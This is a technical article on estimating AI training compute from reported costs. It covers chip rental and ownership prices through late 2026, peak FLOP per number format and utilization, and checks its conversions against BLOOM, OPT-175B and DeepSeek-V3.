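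### Costs that the hourly rate leaves out

The $0.70 covers servers, networking and electricity. A company's own figure for its computing costs may include other expenses, and each one means the same total bought fewer chip-hours.

The formula counts only the hours that a run uses, but a cluster also loses value while it sits idle between jobs. If chips are idle 20% of the time and the company spreads the whole loss over the working hours, the loss per working chip-hour rises from $0.64 to $0.80, or about $0.85 with electricity. Utilization is separate because it applies only while a chip is running a job.

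Cottier and colleagues also left out interest. At an illustrative 8% a year, financing the $17,400 would cost about $1,400 a year, or 16 cents an hour, a quarter of the depreciation.

The A100 rate also leaves out buildings, cooling equipment, maintenance and data center staff. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. Applying that share to the A100 raises its rate to about $0.87 an hour if the 60% excludes networking, or $1.07 if networking is included. The share describes data centers in 2026, so it is only a rough guide to 2022.

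If the 60% share leaves out interest, together these give $1.30 to $1.55 an hour, close to the $1.71 for a three-year rental. Much of the gap between rental and amortized prices in the paper is therefore probably real costs that the formula omits, and the rest is the cloud provider's profit. For a developer that owns its data centers and reports their full cost, the appropriate price would be closer to the rental price.

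### Google's TPUs

Google's TPUs had no purchase price when Cottier and colleagues wrote, so they made two estimates of what each generation cost Google and took the geometric mean of the two.

The low estimate starts from the probable cost of manufacturing Nvidia's H100 systems, $8,665 per chip including the server and network, and scales it by the TPU's relative speed and release date. For the TPU v4, released in 2021, this gives about $2,200 for the chip alone. It leaves out research and development, the effect of Google's smaller production runs, and the cost of designing the chip with Broadcom. The high estimate is the price a similar chip would have sold for. Based on a comparison with the A100, it is about $12,100, which includes a markup like Nvidia's.

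The geometric mean of the low and high estimates is about $5,200 for the TPU v4 and roughly $5,000 for every generation. With the server and network factors, a TPU v4 costs about $10,400 installed, a third of the A100's $30,600, although it is about nine-tenths as fast. At the same age of 1.75 years, the TPU v4 loses $0.22 of its value per hour, compared with $0.64 for the A100. The low and high estimates would put the TPU v4's hourly loss at $0.09 and $0.51.

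This is why the estimates for Gemini Ultra differ widely between cloud prices and Google's own costs. The range of production costs alone can change a compute estimate more than fivefold, so a dollar figure from Google is harder to convert than one from a company that buys its chips. Google has since started selling TPU systems to outside customers, and the sales contributed to its cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Sale prices may become public, but they will include Google's profit.

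### Rental prices from 2025 to late 2026

The rental rate for an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. For most of 2025, observers had expected Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) to become cheaper to rent as the newer Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI agents, open models and video generation, and to a memory shortage that made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters.

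Short-term prices rose faster. Much of the public data comes from Ornn, a platform for trading computing time that publishes a price index. The venture investor Tunguz reported Ornn's B200 prices for the spring, and 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported its prices for three chips in September. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), both from the small outlet EconoTimes, cover October and November.

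| Date | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 | Kind of price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | | | | One-year contract |
| Early March 2026 | | | $2.31 | | Ornn index |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | | | | One-year contract |
| April 2026 | | | $4.95 | | Ornn index |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | | Ornn index |
| 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | | | | Completed rentals |
| 28 November 2026 | | | $9.52 | $10.85 | Implied price |

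The rows come from different indices, so small differences between them mean little. The overall rise is clear, but its size varied greatly by chip. According to the Ornn data that Andreessen Horowitz cited in late October, rates had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Multiplying an old price by a general rate of increase would therefore give a poor estimate for most chips.

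The kind of price still mattered in October 2026. Completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in one index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. EconoTimes warns that the two measures use different data and can't be compared directly, though one would expect advertised rates to be higher. Nebius, a specialist AI cloud company, raised its list price that month from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Dividing a company's bill by Google's July list price of $11.06 would give about a quarter as many chip-hours as dividing it by the $2.74 average.

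The price per chip-hour can depend more on when the contract was signed than on when the model was trained. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had signed two or three years earlier. In November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors that customers renewing multiyear Hopper rentals had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Two developers training on the same type of chip in the same week could therefore have paid rates that differed by a factor of two.

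Very few such contracts become public, but SpaceX disclosed one as it prepared to list its shares. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. According to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* (2026), the prospectus gives the capacity as about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, with the associated processors, storage and networking. That is about $3,850 per chip per month, or $5.27 per chip-hour if SpaceX delivers all the chips and they are available around the clock.

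The $5.27 is an average over different chips. One of the two sites holds H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, and an H100 hour was worth far less than a GB200 hour. Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to serve its customers, so the contract is evidence about the price of computing, not the cost of a training run.

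Some prices began to fall in late November. In a note to clients, SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its rate for small, short-term Blackwell clusters from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, and was offering a cluster of about 50,000 H200s at around $5 per chip-hour. TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%* (2026) adds, from the same note, that the new Blackwell rate was roughly what SpaceX charged Anthropic and Google for large volumes, and that the H200 offer was about 23% below the latest transaction price. New Street Research, an analyst firm, thought SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices closer to what large customers paid, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026).

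If those second-hand reports are right, a large customer buying Blackwell time from SpaceX paid at least the $9.52 in the November index, and the discount that Cottier and colleagues had assumed for big commitments was gone. In China, a longer commitment still brought a small discount. In October, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* recorded a five-year quote for H100 servers of roughly $2.20 per chip-hour, about 3% below a one-year quote. For a run in 2026, a contract price for the right chip and year is better evidence than the three-year commitment price, which is no longer a safe default.

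S&P Global Energy, which publishes reference prices for oil and gas, is adding daily US rental prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, so daily figures should become easier to find. The prices cover on-demand and interruptible rentals, but not the long contracts that AI labs sign.

### How far a range of $1.50 to $3.00 goes

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour to estimate what the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent on final training runs. It assigns a 10% chance that the true price was below this range and a 10% chance that it was above, with a median of about $2.12.

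A rental price suits these two companies because MiniMax rents all the computing it uses for research and development, and Z.ai rents most of its own. The range also suits the period. Denain and Wu studied spending from the second half of 2024 to September 2025, and the H100's one-year contract rate was $1.70 per chip-hour soon afterwards. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

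For runs in late 2026, the $1.50–$3.00 range fits only the H100, and only partly. Completed H100 rentals in October, at $2.74, were within the range, but the Ornn index in September, at $3.28, was above it. The H200 and B200 were well above the range by September, and by November the B200 cost more than three times the upper end. Applying the range to a company that rented Blackwell chips in autumn 2026 would overstate its chip-hours by a factor of three to six.

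Denain and Wu treat the price as a market condition and use the same value for every model in each round of their simulation. This is sensible, but it means that a wrong price shifts all the estimates for a period in the same direction, so averaging over many models doesn't remove the error.

### Which way the error runs

A rental price includes costs and profit that an owner doesn't pay, so dividing an owner's internal cost by it underestimates chip-hours and therefore FLOP. Dividing a renter's bill by an ownership cost overestimates both. For the A100 in mid-2022, $10 million buys 5.8 million chip-hours at the rental price and 14.3 million at the ownership cost, so using the wrong one changes the estimate by a factor of 2.4.

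The gap between rental and ownership costs is probably larger for the newest chips in late 2026. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, so Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data center would hold about 480,000, at about $79,000 each including the building. Spreading the $79,000 over five years and adding running costs gives about $2 per chip-hour before interest. The rental price in November was $10.85, more than five times as much.

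This comparison is rough because it mixes two sources and depreciates the building as quickly as the servers. It also uses a short-term price from a shortage. Prices in long contracts signed earlier are probably much closer to cost. SemiAnalysis estimates that such contracts usually earn the provider an annual percentage return in the teens, which leaves little room for a fivefold markup.

Which price applies is often clear. Google owned the chips it trained on, so an ownership rate applies to its internal costs, while a rental rate applies to MiniMax's bills. OpenAI's position in 2022 was less clear, because it used Microsoft's machines under a partnership whose hourly rate neither company published. In such cases, it's better to calculate compute at both rates and use the results as the ends of a range.

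## Converting chip-hours into FLOP: chip generation, number format and utilization

Once the chip-hours are known, the remaining factors in the formula are the chip's peak performance, H, and the utilization, U. At 35% utilization, a chip-hour gives about 1.2e18 FLOP on an H100 and 3.9e17 on an A100, so mistaking one chip for the other changes the estimate about threefold. Data sheets also list several peak figures for the same chip, and utilization ranges from a few percent to more than half.

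### Which chip the run used

The chip used in the estimate has to match the date of the training run, which can be long before the cost is reported. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, when the H100 was already on sale. But OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, according to Cottier and colleagues, and Nvidia released the H100 that September. An estimator who went by GPT-4's release date could pick the H100, which is 3.2 times as fast as the chip OpenAI used.

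If the training dates are unknown, an estimator can work backwards from the release date. Cottier and colleagues did this by allowing two months for evaluation and writing, and they assumed a 33-day run when the length was unpublished. Two months can be far too short, since GPT-4 was released seven months after training.

The developer's usual supplier narrows the choice further. Google trains on its own TPUs, OpenAI used Microsoft's Nvidia clusters in 2022, and the Chinese developers in the previous section rented H800s. Sales data help with recent runs. By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). However, developers also train on chips they bought or rented years earlier.

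Sometimes the developer could plausibly have used either of two chips. An older guide by Epoch AI suggests taking the geometric mean of the speeds of chips in use that year. For a cost conversion, taking the geometric mean of FLOP per dollar is better, because the faster chip usually costs more per hour. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilization, an A100 gives about 2.0e17 FLOP per dollar and an H100 about 6.2e17. Their geometric mean is √(2.0e17 × 6.2e17) ≈ 3.5e17, which is off by a factor of 1.8 whichever chip the developer used. The ordinary average, 4.1e17, would be 2.1 times too high for an A100 and 1.5 times too low for an H100.

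If the evidence favors one chip, the mean can be weighted by raising each value to the power of its probability. With a 75% chance that the chip was an A100, this gives (2.0e17)^0.75 × (6.2e17)^0.25 ≈ 2.6e17.

For a run that used both chips, the estimator splits the money between them, converts each part to FLOP and adds the results. If half the money went to each chip, the ordinary average of 4.1e17 is correct.

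### Reading the data sheet

Nvidia's product page lists the H100's BF16 performance as 1,979 teraFLOPS (1.979e15 FLOP per second), with an asterisk marking the figure as "with sparsity". According to a footnote in Nvidia's data sheet, this is twice the speed without sparsity. Sparsity lets the chip skip multiplications by zero, which only helps if many of a model's values are zero. According to Epoch AI's guide, it is relevant only to inference (running a finished model), so training estimates should use the "dense" figure, 9.89e14 FLOP per second. Using the sparsity figure would double the estimate.

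The H100 also comes in several versions. The SXM version goes into the eight-chip servers that large clusters use, while the PCIe and NVL versions are slower plug-in cards. Speeds in the table are in teraFLOPS.

| Version | BF16 with sparsity | BF16 dense | FP8 with sparsity | FP8 dense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 SXM | 1,979 | 989 | 3,958 | 1,979 |
| H100 PCIe | 1,513 | 756 | 3,026 | 1,513 |
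| H100 NVL | 1,671 | 835 | 3,341 | 1,670 |

For the SXM version of the H100, 1,979 teraFLOPS is both the BF16 figure with sparsity and the dense FP8 figure. An older spec sheet, Nvidia (2023), lists the H100 NVL at 7,916 teraFLOPS in FP8, more than twice today's figure, because it covers two linked cards with 188 GB of memory between them. For a large developer, Epoch AI recommends assuming the server version rather than the PCIe card.

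A newer chip doesn't always have a higher peak FLOP/s. Nvidia lists the same peak for the H200 SXM as for the H100 SXM. The H200 has more memory (141 GB compared with 80 GB), and in September 2026 it cost about 40% more to rent. Assuming the same utilization for both chips therefore gives fewer FLOP per dollar for the H200, though its extra memory may raise its utilization.

### The H800 figures

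For the H800, Denain and Wu used 9.89e14 FLOP per second in BF16 and 1.513e15 in FP8. The BF16 figure is right for the SXM version, which DeepSeek used for training. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes this version as similar to the H100 but with slower FP64 arithmetic, which AI training rarely uses, and slower links between chips.

The FP8 figure, 1.513e15 FLOP/s, appears to be for the PCIe card. The SXM's dense FP8 peak is 1.979e15 FLOP/s. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs* lists the PCIe card at 3,026 teraFLOPS in FP8 with sparsity, which is twice the dense figure. Nvidia may not have published a datasheet for the H800 SXM that would confirm its peak. The technical blog zrss found none and relied on resellers' figures, which match the H100 SXM's.

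The mismatch affects only MiniMax-M2, the one model in their sample that Denain and Wu treated as trained in FP8. If MiniMax used SXM chips, their method overstates that model's cost by about 31%, and using the lower peak to convert dollars into FLOP would understate its compute by about 24%.

### Choosing the number format

Using the peak for the wrong number format can cause a much larger error. The H100 SXM's ordinary FP32 peak is 67 teraFLOPS, about a fifteenth of its dense BF16 peak. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that moving from FP32 to 16-bit formats on specialized circuits increased performance about tenfold across the chips it studied.

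If the developer didn't name a format, the training date gives a reasonable default. Epoch AI assumes FP32 for most models trained before 2019. After that, large companies had good reason to use a 16-bit format, and from mid-2020 the popular framework PyTorch used one automatically on supported chips. The DeepSeek team knew of no large open model trained in FP8 before DeepSeek-V3.

According to an Nvidia white paper, Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800, have twice the throughput in FP8 that they have in BF16. Training can't use all of that gain. DeepSeek had to move partial results between parts of the chip to rescale them, which took time, and it kept some calculations in higher precision. The newer Blackwell chips do this rescaling in hardware.

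Peak and utilization must refer to the same number format. If an H100 sustains 3.5e14 FLOP per second, its utilization is 35% of the BF16 peak or 17.5% of the FP8 peak. Either pair gives the same total, but multiplying the FP8 peak by 35% would double it. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, always divides by the BF16 peak. Under that convention, utilization can exceed 100%, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) explains for training in a 4-bit format. When the format is undisclosed, the safest default is therefore the BF16 peak with a utilization measured against it.

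### FLOP per dollar

Combining speed, utilization and price gives

FLOP per dollar = 3,600 × H × U ÷ p

The table uses dense 16-bit peak performance, 35% utilization throughout, and prices from the previous section. For any other utilization U, the last column scales by U ÷ 0.35.

| Chip | Peak (FLOP per second) | Price per chip-hour | Date and kind of price | FLOP per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
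| V100 | 1.25e14 | $1.50 | 2020, Lambda's rental price | 1.1e17 |
| A100 | 3.12e14 | $1.71 | 2022, three-year cloud commitment | 2.3e17 |
| A100 | 3.12e14 | $0.70 | Mid-2022, owner's cost with electricity | 5.6e17 |
| H800 | 9.89e14 | $2.12 | 2024–25, median of Denain and Wu's range | 5.9e17 |
| H100 | 9.89e14 | $1.70 | October 2025, one-year contract | 7.3e17 |
| H100 | 9.89e14 | $2.74 | October 2026, completed rentals | 4.5e17 |
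| B300 | 2.25e15 | $10.85 | November 2026, implied rental price | 2.6e17 |
| TPU v4 | 2.77e14 | $0.22 | 1.75 years after release, Google's estimated cost without electricity | 1.6e18 |

An H100 gives 3.2 times as many FLOP per dollar as an A100 when both rent for $2 an hour. The ratio is about the same if the H100 rents for $1.70 and the A100 for $1.71, but it falls to about 2 if the H100 rents for $2.74 and the A100 stays at $1.71. CodeSOTA's *H100 SXM* (2026) found H100 prices from $1.65 to $6.88 an hour in April 2026. At $6.88, a dollar buys only 1.8e17 FLOP, less than it bought on an A100 in 2022.

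Recent Blackwell prices make an even bigger difference. If the B200 has roughly the same peak as the B300, which is 2.25e15 FLOP/s according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection, a dollar bought about 1.2e18 FLOP at the $2.31 price of early March 2026 and about 3.0e17 at November's $9.52. An estimate for a Blackwell run could therefore be wrong by a factor of four if the contract date is unknown. The exact product matters here too, since *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses a peak of 2.5e15 FLOP/s, 11% more, for a chip in a 72-GPU rack.

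The TPU v4 looks cheapest because its price is an estimate of what the chip cost Google. An A100 of the same age, also priced without electricity, is a fairer comparison and gives about 6.1e17. The TPU's range of estimated production costs would put it between 6.8e17 and 3.9e18. The TPU v4, from 2021, is the newest TPU that Cottier and colleagues priced. For later generations, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* compiles data-sheet figures for more than 180 accelerators, but an estimator still needs a price that reflects Google's ownership of the chips.

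### What utilization measures

Developers usually call utilization "model FLOPs utilization", or MFU. They calculate it by multiplying the tokens a cluster processes per second by the FLOP the model needs per token, then dividing by the cluster's peak FLOP per second.

The "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools report is the share of time a chip is busy. It differs from MFU because a busy chip may be waiting for data from memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that this percentage can stay high while MFU falls. Using a 95% reading in place of a 35% MFU would make the compute estimate 2.7 times too high.

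Even MFU figures vary with what the developer counts. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 of Nvidia's GB200 chips that discarded intermediate results to save memory and recalculated them later. Counting the repeated work raised the reported utilization from 26% to 33%, close to the 34% estimated from hardware counters. The definition in this report counts only operations the model requires, so 26% is the right figure for estimating training compute.

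A utilization percentage also depends on which peak speed it is measured against. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an average of 5.58e14 FLOP per second on each of 128 H100s for its small models. This is 56% of the H100's official peak, but 70% of the fastest speed the chip is thought to reach in practice when multiplying large matrices. Multiplying the official peak by 70% would therefore overstate compute by about a quarter. The gap between official and achievable speed varies by chip. *LLMQ* (2025) found that Nvidia's L40S reached only three-quarters of its advertised peak in a plain matrix multiplication, while a consumer chip, the 5060 Ti, slightly exceeded its own.

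### Typical values for pre-training

Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilization for large distributed runs. Its older guide lists 25% for GPT-3, 43–52% for a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying to maximize utilization, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

Utilization usually falls as clusters grow because chips spend more time exchanging data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates a communication overhead of about 10–15% at 64 GPUs when each chip holds part of the model's data. Splitting the model's layers into four consecutive stages adds another 15–25% overhead because some chips sit idle at the start and end of each batch. The guide still recommends aiming for more than 40% utilization.

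For H800 clusters, Denain and Wu assume a lower utilization range of 15–35% (10th to 90th percentile) because, they say, the H800 has the same peak performance as the H100 but worse memory and interconnect bandwidth. The interconnect explanation is well supported. Links between H800 chips within a server run at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100, and DeepSeek's team devoted up to 20 of each chip's processing blocks, about a seventh of the total, to communication. The memory explanation is doubtful, because Lenovo Press lists only link speed and FP64 performance as differences between the two chips.

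| Run | Chips | Utilization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM | 384 A100s | 48% |
| Llama 2 70B | A100s | 40% |
| *Deep Ignorance* models | 128 H100s | 56% |
| Image and video model in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* | 256 GB200s | 26% |
| Beam, pre-training | B300s | 21% at a steady pace, 18% on average |

Utilization in the two Blackwell runs is well below the 30–50% range. One reason may be that chips' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their ability to move data. Beam is also a mixture-of-experts model, so its chips must constantly send tokens to one another during training. Two runs are too few to set a new default, but about 15–35% would be a sensible range for a Blackwell run with undisclosed utilization. At Beam's average of 18%, the B300 row in the FLOP-per-dollar table falls from 2.6e17 to 1.3e17.

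### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts can take most of the chip time. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip loads parameters from memory but does little arithmetic with them. Generating a token also takes about a third as many FLOP as training on one. Chips may also have to wait while other programs run and grade the attempts.

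Denain and Wu give RL utilization as 5–20% in the main text of their article but 1–10% in the appendix that describes their simulation, and they don't explain the difference. The geometric midpoints are 10% and about 3%, so the choice of range changes an RL compute estimate roughly threefold. Until better measurements appear, an estimator should keep the full range of 1–20%. For an H100 at $2 per hour, that range gives 1.8e16 to 3.6e17 FLOP per dollar, below the 6.2e17 for pre-training.

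Pre-training for Reflection's model processed 23.8 trillion tokens with 23.4 billion active parameters, so the short formula gives 6 × 23.4e9 × 23.8e12 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP. At 18% of the B300's peak, this took about 2.3 million chip-hours. Reinforcement learning ran on 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks. If all of them worked throughout, that is about 7.1 million chip-hours, or about three times as many as pre-training.

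| Assumed RL utilization | RL compute | Pre-training plus RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5.7e23 | 3.9e24 |
| 5% | 2.9e24 | 6.2e24 |
| 10% | 5.7e24 | 9.1e24 |
| 20% | 1.1e25 | 1.5e25 |

Depending on utilization, RL could have used much less compute than pre-training or more than three times as much. Applying 35% utilization to all 9.3 million chip-hours would give 2.7e25 FLOP, which is 1.8 to 6.8 times the totals in the table. The calculation leaves out an intermediate training phase and uses the same peak FLOP/s for both phases, but neither simplification changes how sensitive the result is to RL utilization.

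For a bill that covers both phases, the right value is an average weighted by chip-hours:

U = f × U(pre-training) + (1 − f) × U(RL)

Here f is the share of chip-hours that went to pre-training. If utilization is 35% in pre-training and 5% in RL, average utilization is 29% when f is 80% and 12.5% when f is 25%, which is roughly its value for Beam. Recent reasoning models need this adjustment, but models from before 2024 generally don't.

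### Matching utilization to the bill

A customer pays for every reserved chip-hour, including time lost to crashes and restarts. Developers often report utilization while training is running smoothly, so multiplying that figure by all the billed hours gives too much compute. The value to use is

billed utilization = FLOP the model required ÷ (billed chip-hours × 3,600 × peak)

Reflection measured 21% utilization at a steady pace, but 18% averaged over all training steps, because the cluster was slow to warm up after restarts. The 18% still excludes time when no steps were running. If that time made up 10% of the billed hours, utilization over all billed hours would be about 16%, and using 21% would overstate compute by about 30%.

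An estimator should also avoid subtracting idle time twice. The higher A100 cost in the previous section, $0.85 per hour, already includes idle time, so anyone who divides by it should use the chips' utilization during working hours only.

Denain and Wu expect research workloads to have lower utilization than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. The development multiplier of 2.2 from Cottier and colleagues compares amounts of compute, so it needs correcting for this difference before it is applied to dollars. If experiments ran at half the utilization of the final run, each FLOP spent on them would cost twice as much. The multiplier in dollars would then be 1 + 1.2 × 2 = 3.4, and the final run's share of the money would fall from 45% to 29%. The newer shares of 10–23% from three companies are already shares of spending, so they need no such correction.

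## Testing the conversion where cost and compute are both published

A few developers have published both a model's training cost and enough technical detail to calculate its training FLOP. An estimator can convert the cost into a compute estimate without using the FLOP figure, then compare the two.

Each test compares a naive and a corrected compute estimate with the short count, 6 × active parameters × training tokens. The naive estimate treats the reported sum as the cost of the final run, divides it by a rental price for the period, and assumes 35% utilization of the chip's dense 16-bit peak. The corrected estimate adjusts for scope, price or idle time where there is evidence about them.

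### BLOOM

The BigScience collaboration trained BLOOM in 2022 on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. SiliconANGLE (2022) quoted the researchers as saying they had received a compute grant "worth an estimated €3M" from two French research agencies. The euro was worth about a dollar that summer, and Cottier and colleagues treat the grant as a $3 million cost that includes experiments.

At the $1.71 per A100-hour implied by Cottier and colleagues' rental estimate, $3 million buys 1.75 million chip-hours, or 6.9e23 FLOP at 35% utilization. The project's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), reports 176.247 billion parameters and 366 billion training tokens, which gives 3.9e23 FLOP. The cost-based estimate therefore overestimates compute by a factor of 1.8.

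The main reason is that the reported cost covers the whole project, and the final run used only 37% of the project's energy. If cost was proportional to energy use, the final run cost about $1.1 million. Converting that at $1.71 gives 2.6e23 FLOP, which is a third too low.

This time the error comes from the rental price. *BLOOM* reports that the run used 1,082,990 chip-hours, so $1.1 million works out to $1.03 per chip-hour. That is well below the rental price and above the $0.70 ownership cost for an A100 in mid-2022, which seems plausible for a state-owned machine. Converting the cost at the rental and ownership prices gives a range of 2.6e23 to 6.3e23 FLOP, which contains the published compute count. The geometric mean of the range is 4.0e23 FLOP, within 4% of that count.

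That precision is partly luck, because the $3 million figure is approximate. It is the value assigned to a grant, and BLOOM's model page gave the cost as the equivalent of $2–5 million in cloud computing, including preliminary experiments.

The naive estimate also looked better than it was because two errors partly cancelled. Ignoring scope made it 2.7 times too high, while using too high a price cut it by 40%. Assuming slightly too high a utilization then raised it by 10%, leaving it 1.8 times too high. With the same scope mistake but the ownership price, the estimate would have been 4.4 times too high.

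Cottier and colleagues list 1,161,261 A100-hours for BLOOM, probably a slip for 1,161,216, which was the budget of 18 weeks on 384 chips. The run used 7% less than that, which agrees with its published length of 117 days. The $1.71 price still holds because Cottier and colleagues based their cost estimate on the chip-hours they list.

The discrepancy between the chip-hours and the count is larger. BLOOM's chips reportedly ran at about 150 teraFLOPS each, 48% of the A100's peak. Multiplying that speed by the 1.08 million chip-hours gives 5.8e23 FLOP, about 50% more than the count from parameters and tokens.

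*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains the gap by separating "model FLOP" from "hardware FLOP". Model FLOP come from the short count. Hardware FLOP come from the training software, which also counts recalculated intermediate results and counts the other operations more thoroughly. The team expected 150 hardware teraFLOPS to correspond to about 100 model teraFLOPS.

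At 100 teraFLOPS per chip, the chip-hours give 3.9e23 FLOP, within 1% of the count. The utilization to use in the conversion is therefore 32% for BLOOM, not the 48% that Cottier and colleagues, among others, cite. The 32% is the figure to compare with the 40% for Llama 2 70B.

### OPT-175B

Meta's researchers recorded in their training logbook that the OPT-175B cluster cost about $2,500 an hour. The run lasted 793.5 hours, so it cost about $1.98 million. That figure covers only the final run, which makes OPT a good test of the price step on its own.

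*LLaMA* (2023), a later Meta paper, assumes, based on the same logs, that OPT trained for 34 days on 992 A100s. Running 992 chips for 793.5 hours gives about 787,000 chip-hours, and $2,500 an hour for all 992 is $2.52 per chip-hour.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of this run without using the logged rate, getting $1.5 million at cloud rental prices and $0.7 million by their amortization method. Dividing by 787,000 chip-hours gives about $1.91 and $0.89 per chip-hour.

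| Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours from $1.98 million | Error | FLOP at 35% utilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.52 (from the logbook) | 0.79 million | None | 3.1e23 |
| $1.91 (rental estimate) | 1.04 million | 1.3 times too high | 4.1e23 |
| $0.89 (amortized estimate) | 2.23 million | 2.8 times too high | 8.8e23 |

If the price is off by some factor, the FLOP estimate is off by the same factor, whatever the utilization. Here the rental price was much closer than the ownership cost, but it was still too low.

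Cottier and colleagues suggest that either the cluster cost more per hour than the number of chips implies or the logged rate was only approximate. The first would be unsurprising, since their rental prices assume a three-year commitment discount that Meta may not have had. The second is also plausible because a round number like $2,500 looks more like an estimate than an invoiced amount.

### DeepSeek-V3

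DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 with unusually full cost data. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training took 2.664 million H800-hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million H800-hours cost $5.576 million at an assumed $2 per hour.

DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost of $5.576 million converts to 3.5e24 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilization. The model has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3e24 FLOP at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. The cost-based estimate is 6% too high, and counting only the pre-training hours brings it within about 1%.

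This is the best result of any test here, partly because DeepSeek's actual utilization over all the hours was about 33% of the BF16 peak, close to the assumed 35%. The company also reported that it never had to roll the run back to an earlier state, so it wasted little time. Someone who knew that DeepSeek had trained in FP8 and applied the 35% to the chip's FP8 peak would have got 7.0e24, more than double the count.

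This test checks the step from chip-hours to FLOP, but not the price. DeepSeek trained on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, so nobody paid the reported $5.576 million. The company calculated that figure by multiplying its chip-hours by a plausible market rate of $2 per hour. Dividing by the same $2 only recovers the chip-hours that DeepSeek had already published.

An outsider who assumed a different price per GPU-hour would have estimated the compute less accurately. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.9e24 FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours and cost $2.9 million. The compute is 12% below the short count and the hours are 10% below DeepSeek's, but the cost is about half of DeepSeek's $5.576 million because the paper's figures imply a price of only $1.16 per GPU-hour. Converting DeepSeek's cost at that price and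 the paper's implied chip speed gives 5.6e24 FLOP, 1.7 times the short count.

### Did the $5.6 million mislead?

Within weeks, people were comparing the $5.6 million figure with the budgets of American companies. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that comparable models cost fifty times as much. According to the 2025 AI Index, critics objected that the figure left out salaries, capital spending and research.

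Directly after giving the total, DeepSeek's technical report states that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The report also labels the price of $2 per GPU-hour as an assumption and gives the number of GPU-hours, so any reader can substitute another price.

The reply is right about the number, and the independent estimate of 2.5 million GPU-hours makes it hard to argue that DeepSeek hid much of the final run. The reply is less convincing about how the number was presented. The report calls the sum "our total training costs", precedes it with "only", and describes the hours in its abstract as those of the "full training", so a reader who saw only those passages would miss the exclusions.

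Most of the error came from comparing costs with different scopes. The one-fiftieth claim implies that comparable models cost about $280 million. GPT-4's final run, priced at cloud rates as DeepSeek's was, cost an estimated $78 million, or 14 times DeepSeek's figure. Amodei replied that one of Anthropic's models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which would make the gap even smaller.

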